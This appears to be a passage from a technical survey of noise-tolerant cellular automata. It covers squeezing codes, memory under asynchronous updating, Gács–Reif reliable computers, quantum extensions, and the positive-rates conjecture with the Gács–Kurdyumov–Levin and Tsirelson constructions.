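The learned rules are hard to interpret. Lake and Ro designed a family of simpler rules called squeezing codes. Their R code alternates two updates. The first is a vertical AND, in which a cell becomes 1 only if it and its northern and southern neighbours are all 1, so 0s spread up and down. The second is a horizontal OR, in which a cell becomes 1 if it or its eastern or western neighbour is 1, so 1s spread left and right.

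A 5 × 5 island of either kind then develops as follows, with sizes given as width × height.

| Step | Update | Island of 1s among 0s | Island of 0s among 1s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 5 × 5 | 5 × 5 |
| 1 | AND | 5 × 3 | 5 × 7 |
| 2 | OR | 7 × 3 | 3 × 7 |
| 3 | AND | 7 × 1 | 3 × 9 |
| 4 | OR | 9 × 1 | 1 × 9 |
| 5 | AND | gone | 1 × 11 |
| 6 | OR | – | gone |

The island of 1s becomes flatter and wider until its height reaches zero, while the island of 0s becomes taller and narrower until its width reaches zero.

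An island can grow considerably before it disappears. After k pairs of updates, an island of 1s initially w cells wide and h cells high has area (w + 2k)(h − 2k). If it starts much taller than it is wide, each OR adds two long columns while each AND removes only two short rows. For example, an island 4 cells wide and 40 high grows from 160 cells to 484 in 18 steps, and disappears at step 39. The number of wrong cells is therefore a poor measure of progress under this rule. The island's height is a better one, since every AND reduces it by two.

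The rule is an eroder by Toom's test. An AND followed by an OR is a single monotone rule that reads a 3 × 3 block. Its output is 0 if the three cells of the top row are all 0, or if the three cells of the bottom row are all 0. The convex hulls of these two null sets are parallel segments that do not meet. The left and right columns serve the same purpose for islands of 0s. Lake and Ro use this argument to prove that R and three related codes, F, M and T, are robust memories under synchronous updating.

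Both of R's updates read regions with half-turn symmetry. A majority vote over such regions would fail as a memory, but the argument that shows this also requires the rule to treat 0 and 1 alike. Swapping 0 and 1 leaves R unchanged only if the lattice is also turned by 90 degrees, so R's horizontal boundaries can always move towards the 1s and its vertical boundaries towards the 0s.

The memory of a squeezing code depends entirely on how the errors are arranged. Suppose a fraction q of the cells hold 1, scattered independently, and each cell is equally likely to use AND or OR. In codes such as M, where each update reads two cells, AND gives 1 with probability q² and OR with probability 2q − q². These average to exactly q, so the rule corrects nothing. R reads three cells, and on average it raises the fraction of wrong cells from 10% to 13.6%, whereas a majority vote of three would lower it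 to 2.8%. A calculation that ignores correlations between neighbouring cells therefore predicts that R, F and M have no memory at any noise level. This prediction is wrong in two dimensions because errors occur in patches, which the codes squeeze.

### When each cell has its own clock

Synchronous updating assumes a clock that reaches every cell and never fails. Occasional clock failures do little harm, because a cell that misses an update has departed from its rule, which counts as a fault under Toom's theorem. Fully asynchronous updating is a much larger change. If each cell updates at its own random times, once per unit of time on average, about 37% of the cells do not update in a given unit, while others update twice or more.

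In a slight variant of Toom's rule, each cell takes the majority of its southern, western and south-western neighbours. With a common clock, the variant works equally well, because it is just Toom's rule with the whole pattern also moving one cell north-east at every step. Without a common clock, the pattern does not move uniformly, so the two rules are not equivalent in this way. Pajouheshgar and colleagues report that, under biased noise, the variant then no longer clears patches in a time proportional to their width.

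The T code fails more severely. It alternates between taking the OR and the AND of a cell and its eastern and southern neighbours. Without a common clock, each update is an OR or an AND at random. Whenever the three cells disagree, OR gives 1 and AND gives 0, so the result is equally likely to be either. In Lake and Ro's simulations, the edge of an island becomes a disordered region that expands across the lattice even without noise. They also simulated intermediate cases, in which each cell updates at each step with probability α. Without noise, T still corrects errors if α is above about 0.385, so the cells need to be only loosely synchronized.

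R, F and M still work as memories without a common clock. They clear round patches in time proportional to the radius, and in simulations at low noise their memory lifetimes grow exponentially with L. But they tolerate little noise. Under unbiased noise, again measured as random replacement, the threshold of R falls from about 15% with a common clock to about 2.5% without one. F tolerates about 1.1% and M about 0.3%.

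All 37 learned memories also worked in asynchronous simulations, although their training was entirely synchronous. Some rules even need asynchrony. Pajouheshgar and colleagues altered several of their memories so that a cell turns to 1 if its whole 3 × 3 block is 0. On a common clock, a lattice of 0s becomes a lattice of 1s in a single step. With separate clocks, the cells turn one at a time, their neighbours usually correct them, and the memory survives at low noise.

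### Proofs without a common clock

Lawrence Gray proved in 1999 that Toom's rule keeps its stored bit under asynchronous updating if the noise is low enough. Shashwat Chakraborty and Jong Yeon Lee restate his theorem in *Renormalization for Robust Memory without Synchronization*. The theorem covers monotone rules that meet two further conditions. First, any given state of a cell's surroundings may allow the cell to turn wrong or to turn right, but not both. Second, islands of errors must shrink in place, within boundaries that errors cannot cross.

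Toom's rule meets both. An island still cannot cross its western and southern boundaries, whatever the order of the updates. On the north-eastern side, a wrong cell becomes correct for good at its first update after its northern and eastern neighbours have done so. How long this takes depends on chains of cells that have to update in order. For a cell q diagonals deep in the wrong region there are at most 2^q such chains, and Chakraborty and Lee's argument bounds the probability that it is still wrong at time t by

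4^q e^(−t/2),

if each cell updates once per unit of time on average and there is no noise. A cell 100 diagonals deep is therefore still wrong at time 300 with a probability of at most about 1 in 87,000. So the correct region advances at a steady speed, apart from rare delays.

The five-cell vote A meets the same conditions, by the triangle argument above, so its asynchronous memory is supported by more than simulation. But R violates the first condition, because a cell with a 1 beside it and a 0 above it may become 1 through an OR or 0 through an AND.

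To prove that R works anyway, Chakraborty and Lee divide the lattice into large blocks and time into long intervals, and call a block wrong if it contains any wrong cell. They then compare the blocks with a synchronous automaton in which a block becomes correct if a long enough row of blocks directly above or directly below it is correct. Like the synchronous R code, this automaton is an eroder because the two rows do not meet. They must then show that the real cells nearly always do at least as well as this block rule.

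Suppose the lattice stores 0 and a row of wrong cells lies just below a correct row. An AND always corrects a cell in the wrong row, because the cell above it holds 0. An OR makes a corrected cell wrong again if its east or west neighbour is wrong. If ANDs occur at rate 1 and ORs at rate μ, errors in this row spread no faster than in the contact process, a standard model of infection in which each infected cell recovers at rate 1 and infects each healthy neighbour at rate μ. On a line, the infection dies out if μ is below a critical value of about 1.649, and the probability that a cell in the row is wrong then falls exponentially with time.

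The correct region can thus clear a block row by row. If the block is H rows high, allowing time of order log H for each row makes a failure anywhere in the block unlikely. During this time, errors spread in from the sides by a distance of order log H per row, or H log H in total. The proof therefore uses blocks about H log H cells wide, so that the loss at each side is at most a fixed number of blocks.

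A block can still fail in two ways. The updates may come in an unlucky order, which becomes less likely as H grows, or noise may occur in or around the block during the interval, which becomes more likely as H grows. Chakraborty and Lee first choose H large enough to make the first kind of failure rare, then choose the noise low enough to make the second kind rare at that H. One fault can spoil several blocks, but only a bounded number. If each block fails with probability at most p, the probability that n given blocks all fail is therefore at most p^(n/K) for some constant K. This is Toom's noise condition with p^(1/K) in place of ε, so his synchronous theorem applies to the blocks, and through them to the asynchronous cells.

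Exchanging 0 and 1 and turning the lattice by 90 degrees gives the same result for a stored 1, provided that 1/μ is below the critical value. R therefore keeps both values if

0.61 < μ < 1.65,

approximately. The two kinds of update do not have to be equally frequent. The figure 1.649 is a numerical estimate, but the critical value is known rigorously to exceed 1, so the case of equal rates does not depend on it.

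Like most proofs of this kind, this one gives no useful noise threshold. Simulations suggest that the threshold becomes very low near the ends of the range. When ANDs were 0.65 times as frequent as ORs, just inside the range, the lifetime of a stored 0 fell as L increased from 52 to 56, even at the lowest noise rates simulated. At a ratio of 0.5, outside the range, a 60 × 60 square of 1s kept spreading sideways even without noise.

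The contact process also explains why R loses its memory in three dimensions without a common clock, although a synchronous version keeps it. With ORs along two axes and ANDs along the third, the exposed layer is a plane. Errors there spread at least as fast as an infection with rate ½ per neighbour. This rate is above the estimated critical value of 0.41 for a plane, so the errors can persist indefinitely next to a correct layer.

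Chakraborty and Lee also designed a two-dimensional rule, with updates A′ and B′, that avoids the limit on rates. Under A′, a cell becomes 1 if its eastern neighbour holds 1 or if its northern and southern neighbours both do. Under B′, it becomes 1 only if its northern neighbour and at least one of its eastern and western neighbours hold 1. In a row of wrong cells below a correct row, B′ always clears a cell, while A′ copies the eastern neighbour's state. Copying moves errors along the row without increasing their expected number, so the row clears no matter how frequent A′ is. They prove that this rule keeps both values at any positive ratio of the two rates. When B′ is a hundred times rarer than A′, a square of errors spreads widely as it drifts west, then disappears.

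Their criterion requires boundaries that errors cannot cross on opposing sides of an island. T has no such boundaries, because one of its ORs can bring an error into a correct region from the east or the south, so only correct regions to the south-east of the island are safe. As Chakraborty and Lee stress, this does not prove that T loses its bit. M and F also lack such opposing boundaries, and their islands drift as they shrink, yet both keep their bit in simulations. The criterion cannot distinguish T from the codes that keep their bit. For M and F under asynchronous updating, the evidence is still numerical.

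## Gács and Reif's three-dimensional computer

The memories described so far preserve a single bit. A computer must also update what it stores at every step, correctly, even as faults continue. In 1984 the computer scientist John Reif noticed that Toom's rule could protect a running computation if the lattice had a third dimension. *A Simple Three-Dimensional Real-Time Reliable Cellular Array* (Gács and Reif, 1988) develops the design and proves that it is reliable.

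### A line of cells can run any program

The design starts from a one-dimensional automaton without noise. Such an automaton can carry out any computation because it can simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. A Turing machine has a tape of squares, each holding one symbol, and a head with finitely many states. At each step the head reads the symbol under it, and a fixed table determines which symbol it writes, which state it enters, and whether it moves left, moves right or stays.

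*Self-Correcting Two-Dimensional Arrays* (Gács, 1989) describes the imitation, in which each square of the tape becomes a cell. The cell's state records the symbol, whether the head is there and, if so, the head's internal state. The head moves at most one square per step, so a cell's next state depends only on its own state and those of its two neighbours.

Take a machine that adds 1 to a binary number. The head starts at the last digit, turns 1s into 0s as it moves left, and stops once it has turned a 0 into a 1. With parentheses marking the head, it gets from 3 to 4 in three steps:

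start: 0 1 (1)

step 1: 0 (1) 0

step 2: (0) 0 0

step 3: 1 0 0

Under the transition rule, a cell with the head changes its digit and loses the head, and a cell gains the head if its right neighbour is (1). All other cells stay as they are.

A universal Turing machine can imitate any other Turing machine by reading its description from the tape. One fixed transition rule is therefore enough to run every program. The program is part of the initial states, so noise can damage it like any other data.

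### One plane for every cell

Gács and Reif replace each cell of the line with a plane of cells, all in the same state. The planes stand side by side, so a line at right angles to them passes through one copy of each original cell. In the example, every cell in plane A holds 0, every cell in plane B holds 1 and every cell in plane C holds (1).

At each step, every cell first takes Toom's vote among itself and its northern and eastern neighbours in its plane. If all three differ, it can keep its own state. The original rule then acts on the results along every line. Finally, noise changes each cell's resulting state with probability at most ε. The vote and the original rule form a single transition rule in which each cell reads nine cells, three in its own plane and three in each of the two adjacent planes.

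Suppose noise has just turned one cell of plane B from 1 to 0. Its northern and eastern neighbours both hold 1, so the next vote restores it. The wrong cell also takes part in the votes of its southern and western neighbours, but it has only one of the three votes in each, so it changes nothing. The original rule then acts on a correct line. The table follows the line through the faulty cell and shows what would happen without the vote.

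| Stage | With the vote | Without the vote |
|---|---|---|
| After the fault | 0 0 (1) | 0 0 (1) |
| After the vote | 0 1 (1) | – |
| After the original rule | 0 (1) 0 | 0 (0) 0 |
| Two steps later | 1 0 0 | 0 1 0 |

Without the vote, a single fault makes the answer on that line 2 instead of 4. The vote removes the error in one step. If noise causes a new error at the end of that step, the next vote corrects it in the same way.

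Larger islands take several steps to remove, and the computation can spread them in the meantime. A cell that is still wrong after the vote can cause errors in the cells at the same position in the two neighbouring planes. But the original rule acts only along lines, so it cannot carry an error to a new position within a plane. The vote can therefore shrink an island's outline in every plane at once, even while the island spreads from plane to plane.

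In the worst case, the 3 × 3 island from the section on Toom's rule spreads to one more plane on each side at every step while its outline shrinks as before. The total number of wrong cells then goes from 9 to 3 × 8 = 24, 5 × 6 = 30, 7 × 3 = 21, 9 × 1 = 9 and finally 0, so the island disappears after five steps, whatever program is running.

Toom's test for eroders gives the same answer in general. Each cell is marked 0 if it is right and 1 if it is wrong. In the worst case, a cell goes wrong whenever the vote at its position fails in its own plane or in either neighbouring one. This worst-case rule is monotone. A cell is sure to be right if, in each of the three planes, the same two of the three voters are right. The three possible choices of two voters give the three side faces of a triangular prism, which have no point in common, so the rule is an eroder. Toom's stability theorem therefore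 covers the infinite version of the computer. Gács and Reif remark that Toom probably had not noticed this consequence of his theorem.

*A new version of Toom's proof* (Gács, 2021) shows that if the planes are infinite and ε is below about 3 × 10⁻¹³, each cell differs from the perfect computation with probability at most 96ε at any time. The bound is the same for every program. The output is easy to read because any cell in a plane probably holds the right symbol.

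Stacking extends the protection of Toom's rule from two uniform configurations to every possible history of a one-dimensional automaton. In *Quasicrystalline Gibbs states in 4-dimensional lattice-gas models with finite-range interactions*, Miękisz and Taati (2025) apply this to an automaton whose successive rows can form a non-repeating tiling of the plane. Stacking protects the tiling from noise, and treating time as a fourth dimension gives a model of matter that keeps a non-repeating order at low but nonzero temperatures.

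### How many copies

Infinite planes are useful for proofs, but a computation with S cells and T steps needs only finite ones. Gács and Reif join the opposite edges of each plane, which makes it a torus. (A torus can be folded flat into a square, but the cells at the folds then need a slightly different rule.)

As with Toom's rule on its own, the probability that a plane of side m loses its symbol at a given step falls exponentially with m at low noise, say as qᵐ for some q below 1. There are S planes and T steps, so the chance that any plane ever fails is at most about

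S × T × qᵐ.

To keep this small, m only needs to grow in proportion to log(ST). Each symbol then needs m² copies, which is on the order of log²(ST). Gács credits this figure to Berman and Simon, who improved on the slightly larger planes in the 1988 paper.

Suppose q is ½, a value chosen only for convenience, since the real one depends on the noise rate and nobody knows it precisely. If the original automaton has 1,000 cells and runs for a million steps, ST is 10⁹. Planes of side 40 then reduce the chance of failure to 10⁹/2⁴⁰, or slightly less than one in a thousand. Each symbol has 1,600 copies, so the computer has 1.6 million cells. A run a million times longer needs planes of side 60, with 3,600 copies per symbol, for about the same chance of failure.

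Gács and Reif's computer takes exactly one step for each step of the original, and it was the first reliable design with no slowdown. They conjecture that any reliable cellular automaton that does real computing must use more space and time, combined, by a factor of at least log N, where N is the size of the computation, here ST. Their own design has a factor of about log² N, all of it in space. Storing information without computing can require only a constant factor.

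The proved noise thresholds are again far below the simulated ones. Gács and Reif's proof works for noise rates below 10⁻²⁸, which they call "ridiculously small", and Berman and Simon raised the figure to 10⁻⁷. In simulations by the physicist Charles Bennett, the three-dimensional computer's threshold was somewhat below that of Toom's rule in two dimensions, which is roughly 5%. Gács's 2021 formula for finite planes is simpler but needs even lower noise, since enlarging the planes improves its guarantee only if ε is below about 2 × 10⁻³⁷. At that rate, the computation in the illustration would need no protection, because it would almost certainly finish without a fault.

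### Heat and the common clock

Gács argued in 1989 that a three-dimensional computer of this kind cannot be made arbitrarily large because it would overheat. A vote is irreversible because different inputs, such as 1 1 0 and 1 1 1, give the same result. An irreversible operation turns at least a certain amount of free energy into heat, and every cell performs one at every step. A cube with sides of L cells produces heat in proportion to L³ but can release it only through a surface of 6L², so each unit of surface has to pass the heat of L/6 cells. In a flat array, each cell can have its own line for energy and cooling in the third dimension.

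The problem is milder for a finite computation, because the array is then a rod S cells long and m cells across. Each unit of surface along its sides has to pass the heat from about m/4 cells, which is 10 cells in the shorter run above and 15 in the longer one. This heat load grows without limit, but only as log(ST).

The other limitation is that the computer needs a common clock. Toom's rule can keep a bit under asynchronous updating, since a correct cell never needs to change. But in the computer, a whole plane may have to change its symbol at the same step. If some cells of plane B have changed from 1 to (1) while others have not, voting cannot distinguish a cell that is a step ahead from one that is wrong.

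Without noise, a simple scheme solves this. Each cell stores its current and previous states and its step number modulo 3, and it waits whenever a neighbour is a step behind. Neighbours then never differ by more than one step, so three values are enough to show which is ahead. The scheme slows the computation by only a constant factor.

Noise can damage the step numbers too. *Self-stabilizing synchronization in 3 dimensions* (Cook, Gács and Winfree, 2008) describes six cells in a loop after faults have set their counters to 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2. Each cell has a neighbour that appears to be one step behind, so all six wait forever. The cells around them soon have to wait as well, and new faults accumulate because the waiting cells aren't voting.

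Cook and colleagues designed extra rules that remove such deadlocks in three dimensions. They proved that a damaged region recovers in time proportional to its width if no new faults occur and there are no long queues of waiting cells nearby. They expected the rules to work under continuing noise too, but did not prove it. Wang (1991), in *An asynchronous two-dimensional self-correcting cellular automaton*, had already built a reliable computer without a common clock in the plane, but its organization was much more complicated.

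### Gács's two-dimensional computer

A two-dimensional automaton has no room to give each symbol its own plane. It could instead store each symbol along a line and run the program across the lines, but this requires a one-dimensional memory, and the only ones proven to work are very complex.

Gács's 1989 computer protects its data with error-correcting codes, which need far fewer extra cells than plain repetition. Cells are grouped into colonies, each of which simulates one cell of a more reliable automaton, and groups of colonies simulate larger colonies. A group must repeatedly decode its data, compute with them and encode the result. For this, each colony must store its position in the group and the current stage of the work cycle, and noise can corrupt this information too.

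Toom's rule can repair it because positions and stages follow a regular pattern. Suppose the columns of colonies in each group are numbered 0 to 4 from west to east. A colony should have the number 2 if its eastern neighbour has 3, or if its northern neighbour has 2. Each colony can therefore take the majority of its own number and the two numbers its neighbours imply. Large patches of wrong numbers shrink as islands do under Toom's rule, even if all the larger colonies in the area have broken down.

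The vote now protects the computer's organization, and the codes protect its contents. This reduces the space overhead to a constant factor, however long the computation, but the computer slows down by a power of the logarithm of the computation's size.

### A quantum computer with noisy controls

A quantum computer stores information in qubits, whose states cannot in general be copied, so it cannot use planes of copies. Engineers instead use a quantum error-correcting code to spread the state of one qubit over many. A classical computer usually decides which corrections to make and when. Designs that move these decisions into the lattice have often assumed that the classical part never fails. For example, Selub, Bhardwaj and Lake (2026) place small noiseless processors among the qubits in *Local decoders for fault-tolerant quantum computation and translation-invariant stabilizer codes*.

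*Quantum Memory and Autonomous Computation in Two Dimensions* (Dünnweber, Styliaris and Trivedi, 2026) removed this assumption by adapting Gács's two-dimensional computer. In their quantum cellular automaton, each site also stores a record of its position and of the current stage of the correction cycle. These records are noisy but classical, so the sites can vote on them without disturbing the quantum data. Each site takes the majority of its own record and those of its northern and eastern neighbours, after adjusting for their different positions. A quantum code protects the data, and blocks of sites simulate larger sites that follow the same rule.

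Dünnweber and colleagues proved that, below some positive noise rate, the memory lifetime grows without limit as the lattice grows. The automaton can also run any quantum program, with an overhead in size and time that grows only as a power of the logarithm of the program's size and the required accuracy. They did not estimate the noise threshold. It is still unknown whether the automaton could build its own elaborate starting state from a simple one.

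The proof assumes a common clock. Dünnweber and colleagues outlined a version without a clock, where sites wait for their neighbours much as in the three-value scheme above, but left the full proof for later. In October 2026, Drechsler, Oreg and Aharonov wrote in *Autonomous Quantum Memories from Classical Stochastic Processes* that, except for systems in thermal equilibrium, they knew of no proof in any number of dimensions that a quantum memory can work with the same fixed rule everywhere and no clock.

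## The positive-rates conjecture and simple rules on a line

The memories described so far all need at least two dimensions. For years, probabilists believed that no uniform rule could keep even one bit on a line. The positive-rates conjecture stated this belief precisely:

The positive-rates conjecture concerns one-dimensional automata with finitely many states, in which all cells follow the same rule and read a finite neighbourhood. The conjecture is that such an automaton is ergodic if every cell has a positive probability of entering any state at every update, whatever states its neighbours are in.

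The word "rates" comes from the conjecture's version for asynchronous cells, which change state at certain rates. Gács refuted the conjecture in 1986 with a very complicated automaton, but the arguments for it still explain why simple rules fail.

Gray (1982) notes in *The Positive Rates Problem for Attractive Nearest Neighbor Spin Systems* that a system can retain information about its initial state if it meets only two of three conditions: uniformity, a finite range and positive rates. Stavskaya's rule, from the 1960s, lacks positive rates. A cell becomes 1 if it or its right neighbour holds 1, and noise then turns each 1 into a 0 with probability ε but never turns a 0 into a 1. A line of 0s therefore never changes, and Shnirman and Toom proved in 1968 that a line of 1s keeps some of its 1s forever if ε is small. *Phase transitions in probabilistic cellular automata* reports that this memory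 disappears if every kind of error has a small positive probability. A stray 1 among 0s can then spread, so the line of 0s no longer lasts.

### Two ends and no shape

On a plane, an island's boundary is a closed curve, and Toom's rule uses the curve's direction to shrink the island. On a line, an island has only two ends. A boundary with 0s on its left and 1s on its right could be the left end of an island of 1s or the right end of an island of 0s.

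Suppose a rule moves every 0|1 boundary, with 0s on the left and 1s on the right, rightward at speed v, and every 1|0 boundary rightward at speed w. An island of 1s has a 0|1 boundary on its left and a 1|0 boundary on its right, so it shrinks only if v > w. An island of 0s has these boundaries the other way round, so it shrinks only if w > v, and therefore no such rule can erase both kinds of island.

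For monotone two-state rules, Toom's test leads to the same conclusion without assuming fixed speeds. If the rule erases islands of 1s, it has two null sets whose hulls are separate intervals on the line. Any set of inputs that forces the output to be 1 when they all hold 1 must share a cell with each of these null sets, since otherwise the inputs could force both outputs at once. Its hull therefore covers the gap between the two intervals. Because the hulls of all such sets share this gap, the rule fails the test for islands of 0s.

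Physics seemed to point the same way. In the one-dimensional Ising model, each boundary between unlike neighbours costs a fixed amount of energy, so a long island costs no more than a short one. At any temperature above zero, each pair of neighbours differs with some probability q > 0, independently of the other pairs. The probability that two cells d places apart agree is then

½ + ½(1 − 2q)ᵈ.

This is von Neumann's formula for a decaying memory element, with distance in place of time. However low the temperature, distant cells are almost independent, and the model has only one equilibrium state. The usual dynamics of the model are reversible, which means that in equilibrium every change happens as often as its opposite. Gács cites the ergodicity of such processes and a theorem about voting rules as the two main reasons for the conjecture.

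### Majority voting and Gray's theorem

As the ring of ten cells showed, a majority vote among a cell and its two nearest neighbours leaves long blocks unchanged if there is no noise. If an error turns the 0 next to the boundary into a 1, the boundary moves one cell and stays there. An error one cell further away has the same effect after the next vote:

after the error: 0 0 1 0 1 1

after the vote: 0 0 0 1 1 1

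The same happens in reverse when errors hit the two nearest 1s. At low unbiased noise, each end of an island therefore moves one cell per step with probability about 2ε in each direction. Both ends follow random walks, and so does the island's length. An island of ten cells at ε = 1% typically takes on the order of a thousand steps to change its length by ten. Gács points out that such a walk eventually returns to zero, but the expected time is infinite, and many other islands form in the meantime.

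A rough count shows how long the bit lasts. Two neighbouring cells go wrong together with probability about ε² per step. The resulting island reaches length ℓ before it vanishes with probability of order 1/ℓ, as in a fair game, and needs about ℓ²/ε steps to do so. During that time, a stretch of ℓ cells produces about

ε² × ℓ × (ℓ²/ε) × (1/ℓ) = εℓ²

islands of length ℓ. This number reaches one when ℓ is about 1/√ε, after about 1/ε² steps. At ε = 1%, the bit lasts on the order of 10,000 steps, and a longer line does not help. Park (1997), in *Ergodicity and Mixing Rate of One-Dimensional Cellular Automata*, gives the same order of growth, and adds that voting over a wider neighbourhood only raises the power of 1/ε.

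With biased noise, the ends drift as well as fluctuate, and islands of the favoured value tend to expand.

Gray proved in 1982 that every monotone two-state rule with nearest-neighbour interactions forgets its starting state if its rates are positive and its cells update at random times. His proof compares several copies of the system that use the same random choices, including one that starts with all 0s and one that starts with all 1s. Because the rule is monotone, a copy with any other starting state stays between these two, so it is enough to show that these two come to agree.

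Two further copies start with 1s on one half of the line and 0s on the other, one with its 1s on the right and the other with its 1s on the left. Each has a moving edge, and it matches the copy that started with all 0s on one side of the edge and the copy that started with all 1s on the other. Random choices that favour 1s push the two edges in opposite directions, because the 1s lie on opposite sides of them. For a suitable starting point, the edges end up on opposite sides of any chosen window with probability at least about ½. If the all-0 and all-1 copies agreed between the edges when the edges were close together, they keep agreeing there as the edges separate, so the window has the same contents from both starts. Gray shows that the probability of this does not vanish for large windows, which is enough to prove ergodicity.

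Synchronous updating is harder to analyse because many cells change at once. Gray treated this case in 1987. Gács calls his argument a rigorous but complex proof, while Park calls it an outline.

### The Gács–Kurdyumov–Levin rule

In 1978 Gács, Georgii Kurdyumov and Leonid Levin found a two-state rule that erases both kinds of island on a line. It is also called the soldiers rule, because each cell looks in only one direction, like a soldier facing left or right. Taati (2015), in *Restricted density classification in one dimension*, states it as follows:

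- A cell that holds 0 takes the majority of itself and its first and third neighbours to the left.
- A cell that holds 1 takes the majority of itself and its first and third neighbours to the right.

A cell therefore changes its value only if both of the cells it reads hold the opposite value. The table shows how an island of six 1s evolves when all other cells start at 0.

| Step | Cells 1 to 14 |
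|---|---|
| 0 | 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 1 | 1 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 2 | 1 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 3 | 1 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 0 |
| 4 | 1 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 0 |
| 5 | 1 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 0 |
| 6 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 1 0 0 |
| 7 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 0 1 0 |
| 8 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 1 |
| 9 | 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 |

The left end of the island stays still at first, because the 0s there read other 0s to their left and the 1s read other 1s to their right. At the right end, both the 0s and the 1s read cells across the boundary. An alternating pattern appears there and spreads by one cell per step in both directions. Once this pattern has replaced the whole island, the 0s on the left advance into it at three cells per step and catch up with its right end.

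The speed argument fails here because the 1|0 boundary opens into a third kind of region, which spreads into the 0s and the 1s equally fast. The shorter block disappears first, and the value of the longer block takes over. Swapping both 0 with 1 and left with right leaves the rule unchanged, so it erases islands of 0s in the same way. An island of n cells disappears within 2n steps.

The rule can also clean up a line with infinitely many randomly scattered wrong cells, if they are rare enough and no new errors occur. Taati's proof first removes the small islands of errors that are far from all others. Larger islands then become isolated in turn, and the argument repeats at every scale. As of 2015, nobody had proved that any two-state rule on a line can do this whenever fewer than half the cells are wrong. Bušić, Fatès and colleagues proved in *Density classification on infinite lattices and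 trees* that Toom's rule can do it on the plane.

Continuing noise is a harder test. At a noise rate of 1%, a stretch of 100 cells has about one error per step, so a long alternating pattern rarely survives intact. Park argues that errors stop these signals after a distance that does not depend on the island's length. The ends of a very long island then wander much as they do under majority voting.

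Park proved that the rule forgets if the noise is biased strongly enough. In his model, noise replaces a cell's state with probability p, and the new state is 1 with probability 1 − β and 0 with probability β. If β is below a certain positive constant, the rule forgets for every p > 0, so the noise does not have to be completely one-sided. The same holds when the bias favours 0. Park examined larger and larger regions of space and time and showed that errors towards the favoured value dominate, apart from small exceptions at each scale. Islands of that value then grow steadily and take over the line. Gács had used similar methods to prove that his automaton remembers.

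The rule still forgets much more slowly than majority voting. For small p and strong bias, Park showed that the time before significant loss lies between

2^(c₁ log²(1/p)) and 2^(c₂ log²(1/p))

for two positive constants. If p falls from 1/16 to 1/256, the lifetime under majority voting is roughly squared, while the lifetime under this rule rises to about its fourth power. Earlier simulations had suggested even faster growth, of the form 2^(c/p), which would raise it to the sixteenth power. Park's lower bound holds for any bias, but his upper bound does not.

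These sources leave open whether the rule retains information about its initial state under unbiased noise. Its three inventors conjectured that it does, and Taati still listed it as a candidate in 2015. Park, in *Stochastic cellular automata*, conjectures that it loses this information. Unbiased noise lacks the steady boundary drift that a proof can use when the bias is strong. Simulations also help little at low noise. *Density classification performance and ergodicity of the Gacs-Kurdyumov-Levin cellular automaton model IV* (2017) tested a four-state relative on 400 cells at 150 noise levels, but at the lowest levels an island large enough to overturn the majority would form so rarely that a run without one proves little.

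Toom proposed another related rule, two-line voting, in which each cell holds two bits. The top bit becomes the majority of the cell's bottom bit and the top bits of its two nearest neighbours to the left. The bottom bit becomes the majority of the cell's top bit and the bottom bits of its two nearest neighbours to the right. Correct values enter an island of errors from the left along the top row and from the right along the bottom row. When they meet, they spread outwards at two cells per step and overtake the errors, which are leaving at one. The rule is monotone in its bits, which makes it easier to analyse, and Park proved the same results for it.

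### Tsirelson's fixed hierarchy

Boris Tsirelson had already shown in 1976 that a line of noisy cells can keep a bit if the rule varies with place and time. Balasubramanian, Davydova and Lake (2024), in *A local automaton for the 2D toric code*, describe his design and adapt it into a quantum memory. Tsirelson's design has three basic operations: a cell waits, two neighbouring cells swap states, or three neighbouring cells all take their majority state.

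The design does not try to shrink a large island from its ends. It breaks the island into pieces small enough for a vote of three to remove. Suppose that nine cells store 0 and two of them are wrong:

start: 000 101 000

vote in each block: 000 111 000

swaps: 010 010 010

vote in each block: 000 000 000

The first vote turns two wrong cells into three. The swaps then give each block one cell from every original block, so wrong cells are a minority in every block. Together, these operations act as a majority vote among three blocks.

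The same plan works at larger scales. Each block of three cells acts as a single cell, and each basic operation becomes a sequence of operations on blocks. A block keeps voting internally even while it waits. The next level treats groups of nine cells the same way, and so on. Each level triples the number of cells and makes the cycle six times longer, so a line of 729 cells has six levels and a cycle of 46,656 steps.

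A single fault in a block operation does not change the block's majority, but two faults may. If operations at one level fail with probability ε, those at the next level fail with probability at most about Cε² for some constant C. Once Cε is below 1, the failure probability falls faster at every level. With C = 50 and ε = 0.001, for example, it falls to 5 × 10⁻⁵, then to about 10⁻⁷ and then to about 10⁻¹². On a line of L cells, the probability of losing the bit within T cycles is at most

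T × exp(−αLᵝ), with β = log₃ 2 ≈ 0.63

and α > 0. Tripling the line doubles the exponent. The guarantee holds under the same general noise condition as Toom's theorem, with any bias.

Tsirelson's memory is consistent with the conjecture because its cells do not all follow the same rule. Each cell needs a timetable of when to wait, swap or vote, and noise never damages this timetable. A uniform automaton would have to keep the timetable in its cells' noisy states.

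### What a counterexample has to give up

Each argument for the conjecture depends on a premise that a uniform memory can break. The comparison with the Ising model applies only to reversible dynamics. Gray's theorem requires a monotone rule, two states and nearest-neighbour interactions, so it does not apply to a rule that fails any one of these conditions. The Gács–Kurdyumov–Levin rule fails two, because it reads cells three places away and is not monotone. Changing a cell from 0 to 1 can change its next state from 1 to 0, since a cell holding 0 reads two cells on its left and a cell holding 1 reads the corresponding two on its right. This happens when both cells on the left hold 1 and both on the right hold 0.

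The argument about the two ends assumes that cells near a boundary store only the bit. With more states, they can also record which larger structure they belong to, and the rule can use this to choose which side to correct. Two-line voting's four states are enough to erase both kinds of island but not to withstand strongly biased noise. Gács notes that his counterexamples are neither monotone nor reversible, and that their cells have very many states.

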